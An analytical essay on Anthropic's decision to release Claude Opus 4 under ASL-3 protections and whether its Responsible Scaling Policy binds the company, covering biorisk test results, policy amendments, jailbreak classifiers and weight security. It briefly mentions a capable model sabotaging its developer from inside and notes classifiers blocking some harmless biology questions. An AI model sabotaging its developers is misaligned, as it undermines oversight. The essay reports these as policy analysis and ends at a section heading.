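# The ASL-3 decision for Claude Opus 4 as evidence that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy binds the company

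## What Anthropic's policy required before Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, under stricter protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model needed them. Some observers cite the decision as proof that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) constrains the company. Others reply that the step placed little burden on Anthropic, that the company had chosen it in advance, or that the company had loosened the rules beforehand.

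The RSP is a voluntary policy that Anthropic first published in September 2023. It is built on what Anthropic (2026) calls conditional, or if-then, commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, such as enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic modeled the policy on a framework from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. Anthropic also hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and so build them sooner.

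Anthropic has revised its policy several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4, so any claim about what the company had to do for that model has to start from this version's wording.

### Standards and thresholds

The safeguards come in numbered tiers, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had deployed every model before Claude Opus 4 under its baseline, the ASL-2 Standard. Under ASL-2, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses automated tools to detect misuse, enforces a usage policy and pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards). It also needs a security system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers".

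The ASL-3 Standard raises the requirements for both deployment and security. For deployment, Anthropic must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It must map the ways an adversary could misuse the model, layer its defenses, and run attack exercises showing that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. It must also quickly find and fix breaches, and account for copies of the model running on partners' platforms.

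For security, the policy required Anthropic to protect the model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, against most attempts at theft. Whoever steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. The requirement covered attackers such as organized criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not state programs that target Anthropic specifically. An amendment in version 2.2 also excluded insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic expected this level of security to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, one of the few figures in the policy that indicate how much effort compliance takes.

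A model moves from ASL-2 to ASL-3 when it reaches a Capability Threshold, a level of dangerous ability that requires stronger safeguards. Of the several thresholds in version 2.2 of the policy, the one at issue for Claude Opus 4 was CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds", meaning people with something like an undergraduate science degree, in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". This full definition is in an appendix. The summary table in the body of the policy has a narrower wording, "create/obtain and deploy", under which help with a single stage might not count. Anthropic refers readers to the appendix for the detail, so the broader wording presumably governs.

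To apply the definition, Anthropic compares what an attacker could do with full access to the model against what the same attacker could do with the online resources available in 2023. It assumes the attacker has money and up to a year, but starts with no specialized expertise. Anthropic acknowledges in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of the specific capabilities that concern it, which it treats as sensitive. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", so outsiders can't tell from the text whether a given model has passed CBRN-3.

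### The decision rule

The policy required full testing when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that went through it. Anthropic defined that as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques.

1. Anthropic tests the model. It must map the likely routes to harm, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and try hard to draw those skills out. For this it uses versions of the model without safety training, because a real attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it. It also makes an informal forecast of how far scores will rise before the next round.
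2. If the company determines that the model is "sufficiently below the relevant Capability Thresholds", it keeps the ASL-2 Standard.
3. If it is "unable to make the required showing", the commitment reads: "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic then upgrades to ASL-3 and runs a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4, the next tier up.

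The stricter standard applies unless Anthropic can show that a model is far enough below the threshold. An inconclusive result therefore has the same consequence as a finding that the model is dangerous. In the glossary, the company defines ASL-3 as the safeguards "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate".

Anthropic had put the rule in this form in October 2024, with version 2.0. Earlier versions relied on evaluations specified in advance. Version 2.0 instead required an affirmative case that the model is far enough from the threshold, on the grounds that predefined tests may miss new risks or turn out overly conservative. The new rule is stricter in that Anthropic must argue for leniency instead of waiting for a test result to require stronger safeguards. But no particular score now obliges the company to act, and its own executives hear the argument.

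Those executives are the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff whose job is to see that the company designs the policy well and follows it. In 2025 they were Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, both co-founders. Staff write up the test results in a Capability Report, and the two executives "make the ultimate determination". If they decide to deploy, they must first share the decision and the report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. The policy gives neither the board nor the trust a vote on the determination.

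Nothing in version 2.2 forbids Anthropic from applying ASL-3 to a model that does not need it. The closest thing to express permission is a footnote to the decision rule, in which Anthropic anticipates "a substantial period" when models are "not demonstrably close" to a threshold, but the company cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction and so will "choose to implement the Required Safeguards". The word "choose" is odd because, under the main text, Anthropic *will* upgrade if it cannot make the required showing.

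In its release-day announcement, Anthropic described using a higher standard as both required and allowed. It first called the higher standard one "we are required to implement" whenever it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. A few paragraphs later, it wrote that the RSP "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. "Required" fits the policy better than "allows", because the rule prescribes ASL-3 when the company is unsure whether a model has crossed CBRN-3. Using ASL-3 would have been voluntary only if Anthropic could have made the case for ASL-2 and decided not to.

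### The precedent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Three months before Claude Opus 4, Anthropic followed the same procedure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and released it under ASL-2 rather than ASL-3, in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on the model, presents the evidence for that decision.

The test closest to CBRN-3 was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with the model than with the internet alone. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of the model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants from an outside firm, Sepal, averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. The uplift was about 2.1 times in both cases.

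Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 5 times or more in a real-world trial would add significant risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The company adopted a similar threshold for its written exercise. It regarded this as conservative because a written plan leaves out hands-on skill, materials and persistence.

Other results were less reassuring. The model scored 69.7% on a long task that approximates acquiring a virus. Anthropic would rule out the threshold at scores below 50% and treat it as reached at scores above 80%. The model also beat the human baseline on a virology test with images. A set of laboratory-skills questions had become too easy for Anthropic to keep using it to rule anything out, and one Anthropic employee's weapon plan scored 91%. Anthropic weighed these results against the finding that no participant, even with the model's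 help, produced a convincing plan without critical failures. Deloitte's experts also judged that the model still made errors that would have prevented real-world success.

Anthropic's verdict of "sufficiently far away" was therefore a judgment based on mixed evidence, reached after several extra rounds of argument between the team that ran the tests and the internal team that critiques its work. The company also warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after that launch to apply the enhanced protections to its next, most advanced model even if it had not by then determined that they were necessary. Whether such an early decision is evidence for or against the policy being binding depends on what "binding" means.

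### Three things "binds" can mean

The most modest claim is that Anthropic's conduct matched the rule. Checking it requires the policy's text, the test results, a description of the safeguards, and an independent party to compare them. The independent party is the hardest to find. The RSP is voluntary, and as Perrigo noted in the TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company itself judges whether it complies and faces no external penalty for a breach beyond possible damage to its reputation.

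Version 2.2 provided for some checking. Staff could report breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party was to review whether Anthropic had followed the policy's procedures, but "not substantive outcomes". Where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO decided what it meant. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the RSP's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but it decided which lapses to include and judged the risk minimal in every case.

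From January 2026, California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Anthropic meets that requirement through a separate document and wrote that the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

In the strict sense, a policy binds a company only if the company acts differently than it would have without the policy. This is harder to show than compliance, since a company can easily comply with a rule that asks for what it would do anyway, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without an RSP. Internal records of plans that changed would help, as would testimony from people involved in the decision or a comparison with rivals that built similar models under weaker policies.

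An early decision does not settle whether the policy binds Anthropic. If staff built the ASL-3 safeguards because they saw the threshold coming, the rule changed their conduct before it formally applied. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026) describes roughly this as a goal from the beginning. Holden Karnofsky developed the idea of such policies with METR and later joined Anthropic to work on its RSP. He argues that a policy can have this effect without ironclad commitments, as long as the company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it has publicly associated with safety. But outsiders would see the same early planning if Anthropic had wanted the safeguards anyway.

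It is much harder to show that Anthropic would obey the rule when doing so required a large sacrifice. That would take an episode in which Anthropic gave up a launch date, many customers or a training run to comply, without first rewriting the rule. On paper, version 2.2 could require such sacrifices. If a model required ASL-3 and Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place at once, it had to find interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model or, where the gap was in security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model of comparable or greater ability until ASL-3 security was ready. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

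Anthropic had also left itself ways to loosen its requirements. In a footnote, it said it might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. In that case it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. The board could also amend the policy on a proposal from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the trust. Anthropic had amended it in March 2025, when among other changes it dropped a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 evaluations by the time it built ASL-3 models. It would replace most of the policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic did have to publish each new version before the changes took effect, so anyone who suspects that it loosened a rule to avoid complying can at least compare the dates.

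## The decision of May 2025: test results, explanation and cost

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. Both models went through largely the same tests at the same time, so comparing them is the best public way to see how the company applied its rule that ASL-3 applies unless it can show a model is far enough below the threshold.

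Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models reports the results, nearly all of which concern biology. Anthropic relied on the UK and US government AI institutes for chemical weapons tests and ran none of its own. It relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks, and it does not publish those results. It also withheld some biological thresholds and scores as too sensitive.

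### The scores

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift over the internet alone) | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more adds significant risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Long virology task 1 (five attempts) | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 (five attempts) | Same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge questions (answers better than experts') | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
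| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Laboratory-skills questions | Human level on all four parts | Close to human level | Human level on three parts |
| Conversations with biosecurity experts | None fixed | Some improvement, too little to increase harm | Substantially more risk in some areas |

In the planning trial, groups of 8–10 people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, under much the same conditions as in the trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25%. The Sonnet 4 group averaged 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

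Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was therefore below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". The scores support that caution. With a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 times means a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's average. That is well within the range of ±13 points that Anthropic gives around the average, though it doesn't define the range.

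The control group's score is just as uncertain. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have reached 2.8 times the control score. In a group of 8–10, one person scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have reduced the average by that much.

The grading had also changed since February, when Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under Deloitte's updated rubric, the older model scored 1.53 times. That drop is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 threshold, which Anthropic did not change. It also means that Opus 4 improved on its predecessor by more than comparing the two published reports would suggest.

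Reassuringly, every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans written with Opus 4. But Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of these failures than the control group did.

The trial's upper threshold, five times uplift, makes little sense. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. Anthropic does not state the maximum score, but if it was 100%, uplift could not have exceeded four times, and the trial could never have produced the result that Anthropic defined as significant added risk. Anthropic also gives a threshold of 0.8 for "raw uplift", which it does not define. Ho and Berg guess that the term means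 the gain divided by the assisted score. If so, 0.8 is equivalent to five times uplift, and Opus 4 scored 0.60.

In the long virology tasks, Opus 4 worked through a multi-step process on its own, using software tools. It passed the rule-in threshold on one task and scored in the middle zone on the other. Anthropic wrote that these results raised its level of concern, but did not treat them as proof that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold.

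Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks, which Anthropic says calls for more evaluation. The company commented only that Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold". But scoring below that threshold is not enough to keep a model at ASL-2. A score under 0.50 would have helped Anthropic clear Sonnet 4.

The question sets showed little difference between the models. Both beat the experts on 17 of the 33 knowledge questions, one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic considers the scores unreliable because people graded the answers. The company considers the virology questions with images too easy to be informative ("saturated") because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg think this is probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%.

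The experts' verdict was clearer. Deloitte staff spent three days questioning the models, including versions without safety training, to assess whether releasing them without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of acquiring a weapon, while Sonnet 4 performed much like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both new models still made critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding, though some might still have succeeded. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

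### How Anthropic reached a verdict

No published threshold separates Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 as Anthropic's decision did. Anthropic's thresholds for the planning trial and the knowledge questions would have cleared both models. The image questions would have flagged both, and the virology tasks would have cleared neither. Opus 4 crossed the rule-in threshold on one virology task, but Anthropic didn't treat that as decisive. Amodei and Kaplan, the two executives who made the determination, had to weigh all the results together, and the experts' opinions probably influenced them a lot.

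For Sonnet 4, Anthropic cited the smaller uplift, the experts' view and the fact that the model consistently trailed Opus 4. It acknowledged that the planning trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. It planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its conclusion.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, found this unconvincing. He argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. He also objected that Anthropic mostly does not explain what its thresholds mean or which tests its conclusion depends on, and he called the thresholds for the planning trial and the knowledge questions "absurd". He noticed that in February Anthropic had declared the laboratory-skills test no longer valid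 for ruling anything out, but in May it reported that its new models were below the test's threshold without mentioning the earlier statement.

A more systematic comparison supports this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked one report each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind against 23 criteria for what outsiders need to know to assess a test. For any single test, Anthropic's report fully or partly met at most 11 of them. None of the three companies specified what result would overturn its conclusion. Reed and colleagues wrote that readers can't tell whether the 33 knowledge questions require recalling facts or planning, because Anthropic printed no example. However, the criteria don't cover uplift trials or expert conversations, the two kinds of evidence Anthropic seems to have relied on most.

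Ho and Berg examined the published biological tests of eight AI developers in June 2025. They were critical of the evidence but sympathetic to the decision. They considered a low score reassuring but a high score hard to interpret. Written tests leave out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment, which skeptics consider the main obstacles for an amateur. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests give no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

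Anthropic had little laboratory evidence of its own. In a 2024 pilot with eight people, it found no sign that Claude helped with basic laboratory work. But the participants who had only the internet also did surprisingly well, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many assume. The pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to be conclusive, and Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study.

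Ho and Berg also complained about secrecy. They accepted that a developer may have to withhold a grading rubric that could help an attacker, but not that this explains why the range of possible scores was left out. Outsiders mostly have to trust the companies, which have an incentive to understate dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg still rated Anthropic's testing the most comprehensive of the eight, with ten biological tests for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

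They still thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the tests make the danger plausible and can't exclude it. Under Anthropic's rule, poor tests are a reason for more protection, so this conclusion follows. The same reasoning would count against leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, although Anthropic had firmer grounds for that decision because of the model's planning result and the experts' verdict.

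### Anthropic's two reasons

Anthropic gave two reasons for protecting Opus 4, and either would have been enough without the other.

After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic chose to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next top model regardless of test results. It said it wanted to be ready before the policy required the safeguards and expected to need practice to get them right. Anthropic was less specific about the timing in its launch announcement, where it said it had anticipated in February that it might take this step and "proactively decided" to do so in the lead-up to the release. It did not publish an exact date. Since Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 throughout training, staff may have seen some early scores before the choice was final.

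The other reason was the test results. Anthropic wrote that it could rule out a need for ASL-4 but could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and called the decision a "precautionary, provisional action". It added that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model approaches a threshold, and that the company was still evaluating whether ASL-2 would have been enough.

If the early choice was firm, Anthropic would have applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 even if the tests had shown it didn't need them. The tests would then have mattered only for Sonnet 4 and for deciding whether Opus 4 needed protections stricter than ASL-3.

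Kaplan emphasized the uncertainty more when he spoke to Perrigo of TIME. He said Anthropic's modeling suggested Opus 4 might help a novice produce a pathogen as dangerous as COVID or worse, but added, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He explained that the model was close enough that the company could not rule out the risk, and in that situation it wanted to "bias towards caution".

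He also said that Anthropic could return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that it didn't need the stricter standard. Anthropic's announcement likewise said that the company "may remove or adjust" the protections. In September 2025, Anthropic still described the step as precautionary and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

### What Anthropic switched on

The main new defense against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that check users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and block dangerous material. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. At first they covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

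Kaplan told Perrigo that even within biology, Anthropic was concentrating on weapons that could cause a pandemic and was not trying to block help with every biological weapon that could kill people. The company also assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it focused on universal jailbreaks, which could provide that sustained help. It did not promise to block single facts that anyone can look up.

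Besides the classifiers, Anthropic added slower, more thorough monitoring of past conversations, hired firms to watch for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and prepared to retrain the classifiers when someone got past them. It offered rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. By the launch it had paid $25,000 for one, which it then fixed. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption from the classifiers.

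Anthropic had some discretion over how much protection ASL-3 required. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledged that the policy's phrase "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" could be read more strictly than the company read it. Anthropic chose to identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in their way. It rejected more demanding readings partly because they could bring "disproportionate costs relative to their benefits". Under the reading it adopted, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten.

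Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. Many were standard practice at security-conscious companies, such as requiring a second person's approval for access and blocking unapproved software on staff computers. A more unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing. The company called this control preliminary and expected to tighten it.

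### What the step cost

Anthropic called the safeguards "significant investments" but did not publish what it spent. The most concrete figure is that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5–10% range that the policy anticipated. This figure isn't a measure of how many people the company added for ASL-3, since some of those employees would have had the same jobs under ASL-2.

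The classifiers also take computing power. Anthropic described the extra load as "moderate", based on pre-launch tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) estimated that an earlier research version of the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The percentage for Opus 4 was probably lower, because Anthropic used smaller classifiers in the released product and a classifier of a given size adds proportionally less to the cost of a larger model.

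Some users had harmless requests blocked. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that the research version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. Biologists had more reason to worry, because when Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist new jailbreaks in one experiment, false positives on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought more training on harmless biology could probably fix this. When it launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025, Anthropic said it had halved false positives since the release of Opus 4, according to CyberScoop.

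Neither Anthropic's launch documents nor TIME's article mentions a delayed release or lost sales. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time. While the company was finishing the safeguards, Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers." Avoiding such losses was part of the plan, because Kaplan hoped that other companies would improve their safety practices if Anthropic showed that it could constrain itself without taking an economic hit.

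## The arguments for and against in 2025

People who thought the policy had worked had a simple argument in May 2025. Anthropic had written down in advance what it would do if it could not show that a model was safe enough for ordinary protections. It could not show this for Claude Opus 4, and it did what it had written. Perrigo called the launch the policy's "first real test" and wrote that "so far, Anthropic has kept to it".

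### The case that the policy worked

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this case in detail in *Claude 4 You*. He thinks the most revealing test of a safety policy comes when a model might be dangerous but nobody can be sure. A company can then look for "a technical reason" why its rules do not apply yet, or it can act like a sane risk manager and assume it is at risk until it learns otherwise. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and it applied ASL-3 without waiting for proof, so Mowshowitz concluded that the company "has passed this test".

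He also thought Anthropic would probably find later that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3 and would lower the protections. He would accept that, because he thought a company that never has to remove unnecessary security is not using enough.

The test results strengthen his argument, because Anthropic could have cited the acceptable uplift score and the critical failures in every plan to keep Opus 4 at ASL-2. It had cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet on evidence that was also mixed, but this time Amodei and Kaplan decided the evidence was not good enough.

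Supporters can also point to Anthropic's preparations long before the tests. Anthropic argues, according to Perrigo, that the RSP gives it an economic reason to build safeguards in time, because a company that isn't ready can't release its next model and may lose customers. The timing is consistent with this argument. When version 2.0 of the policy took effect in October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 and wrote that its teams were already building the deployment safeguards. Seven months later, it switched on much the same system it had described.

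Anthropic's engineers were working toward a standard named in the policy well before the company thought any model needed it. This early work is better evidence of the policy's influence than anything that happened in launch week, though Anthropic had called its plans for this work non-binding and might have built the classifiers without any policy.

Some of the people vouching for the policy had a stake in it. Kaplan, the main source for Perrigo's article, had helped make the decision. Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it hoped other developers would treat the policy as a prototype and that regulators might learn from it, and a successful first test makes both more likely. Perrigo's remark that Anthropic had kept to the policy is a little generous, since the company had published a list of its own lapses in 2024. Mowshowitz wrote from outside the company and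 criticized it in the same article.

### Required or chosen

Anthropic made the episode harder to interpret by presenting ASL-3 as a proactive choice, although its policy required that standard for any model it could not clear for a lower one. Kaplan's wish to "bias towards caution" also sounds like a choice, but Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that his favorite thing about Claude 4 was that the model was so strong that "we had to turn on additional safety mitigations".

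If Leike's wording is right and the policy required the step, Anthropic obeyed a rule when outsiders would have struggled to prove a breach. "Precautionary" then describes the rule, which is cautious by design, and the company deserves credit for both writing and following it.

Skeptics can reply that Anthropic controls the trigger. Under a footnote in the policy, the company upgrades when it is unable to rule out a risk "to our satisfaction", so a company that is easily satisfied will face fewer requirements. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, doubted that Anthropic could really rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Sonnet 4. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a forum post from the day after the launch, he called the evidence about amateurs very weak and pointed out that models already did much better than virology experts on some of the best available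 tests. If he is right, Anthropic applied its burden of proof less strictly to Sonnet 4 than to the more expensive Opus 4. Supporters can answer that Anthropic still applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, on evidence that a less careful company could have dismissed.

If the step was optional, Anthropic did more than its policy required. That is admirable, but it is weak evidence that the policy could make the company do something it didn't want to do. A company that was cautious by choice would have acted the same way, at least until caution became expensive.

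Supporters can reasonably reply that the policy helped cause the decision, even though the decision was voluntary. Anthropic decided early partly to be ready before the policy required the protections, and without the policy there would have been no requirement to prepare for. Its other reason, the need for practice, would apply to any company that expected dangerous models soon, whether or not it had an RSP.

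The conditions for reversing the step suggest that Anthropic leaned toward treating it as optional. Anthropic wrote that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold. The policy's decision rule requires more than that, so a model just under the threshold would meet the announcement's condition but not the policy's. The announcement's looser condition favors Anthropic, though it may only reflect imprecise drafting.

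Both descriptions were probably true. Anthropic chose ASL-3 for its next top model some time after February, and when it released that model, it also could not make the case for ASL-2. The launch shows that Anthropic complied with its policy, but it is a poor test of whether the policy binds the company, because deleting the rule a week earlier would probably have changed nothing.

### The change to the insider rule

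Version 2.2 of the policy took effect eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. Its only announced change concerned company insiders who might steal the model weights.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. In version 2.2, it promised to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

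"Sophisticated" here covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. "Basic" risk comes from insiders without standing or temporary access. An employee who could request temporary access but hasn't yet fits both definitions.

Anthropic explained in the changelog that CBRN-3 concerns the danger of large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which it thinks is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It therefore argued that the few employees capable of stealing the weights don't add much risk. ASL-3 security also applies to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, but Anthropic worries mainly that such a model could sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft. On its web page, Anthropic called the change "a minor revision, amending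 a footnote".

Greenblatt was not convinced that the change was minor. Anthropic had not explained what counts as a system that processes weights or how many employees could get access to one, and he thought a large share of the technical staff could qualify. He also questioned whether the company could still protect itself against organized cybercriminals, whom the standard covers, because hackers typically get in by taking over an insider's account. He added that thieves might want the model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that a stolen model could then spread widely.

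The timing bothered Greenblatt more. The policy requires ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic determines that it cannot rule out the need for it, whether or not it has released the model. If the company made that determination before May 14, it had to meet the old, stricter wording until then, and Greenblatt wondered why it would weaken a requirement it was already meeting.

Greenblatt could think of innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep up. A late security review might have found a problem, which the company contained until it amended the policy. Or Anthropic might have made the determination only after the amendment, within eight days of the launch. Greenblatt hoped the last explanation was wrong, because delaying a decision until the rules got easier would be worse than a lapse. He did not think weaker security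 for Opus 4 was a serious danger in itself, but it troubled him that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

Mowshowitz agreed with him. He praised the ASL-3 decision but called the timing of the amendment "dangerously bad form" and thought it looked as if Anthropic either could not meet the standard in time or had found it too expensive. He did not think the change was justified on its merits either, but he still much preferred a company that publishes its amendments to one with no document.

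In Anthropic's defense, its actual controls may be better than the amended text requires. By the launch, it required a second person's approval for access to the weights, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. Its October 2024 plans had also called for replacing permanent access with temporary access on request. That is good practice, but the new footnote excludes everyone eligible to request access from the standard, so the standard's coverage depends heavily on how many people are eligible.

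The amendment is the strongest evidence against the claim that the policy binds Anthropic, but it is also, oddly, some evidence for it. Outsiders could not check how easily employees could steal the weights, so a company that did not take its policy seriously could have left the footnote unchanged. Presumably somebody at Anthropic compared the security program with the text and thought a mismatch mattered. If so, the policy made the company disclose a gap but not close it.

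### The dropped promise about ASL-4

On the day of the launch, Garrison Lovely pointed to a different amendment in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", which required it to decide what the next level of danger looks like before building models that might approach it. Anthropic withdrew the promise in version 2.1 of the policy, on March 31, 2025, less than eight weeks before it first applied ASL-3.

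Anthropic disclosed the withdrawal, but not prominently. In the changelog at the end of the policy, it wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment because dangerous abilities do not fall into discrete levels. It would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. On its web page of updates, Anthropic mentioned the new commitment but not the old one. Lovely revised his article after publication to clarify that a fuller document linked from that page did discuss the change.

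A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that since October 2024 the levels had referred to sets of safeguards. The company later added that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that Anthropic had originally promised to define "warning sign evaluations" as well, and to do so before it *trained* an ASL-3 model. These tests would show that a model was getting close to the thresholds, and the current policy contained none.

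Both sides can find support in the text of version 2.2. A model reaches its CBRN-4 threshold if it can substantially help the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. An appendix specifies that the model would have to raise a team with the skills of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons program. However, Anthropic promised more information about the safeguards such a model would need "in a future update".

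Anthropic did test Opus 4 for ASL-4 abilities before releasing it and described the tests in its system card, so by the launch it had most of what it had promised to define. But it did not follow the promised order, which matters because a company that fixes its tests before training a model cannot adjust them after seeing what the model can do.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a reader asked whether Anthropic had technically broken even the original promise, since it was only treating Opus 4 *as if* the model had reached ASL-3. By May the answer made no practical difference, because the promise was no longer in force. But the question points to a weakness in provisional decisions, since a company can avoid any duty that depends on a model reaching a level by never declaring that the model has reached it.

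In the same discussion, Lovely agreed that the insider amendment was the more significant retreat. However, he also wrote that Anthropic "appears to be following through on most of its commitments". He disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, which has also invested in Anthropic.

### Cheap safeguards and no outside enforcement

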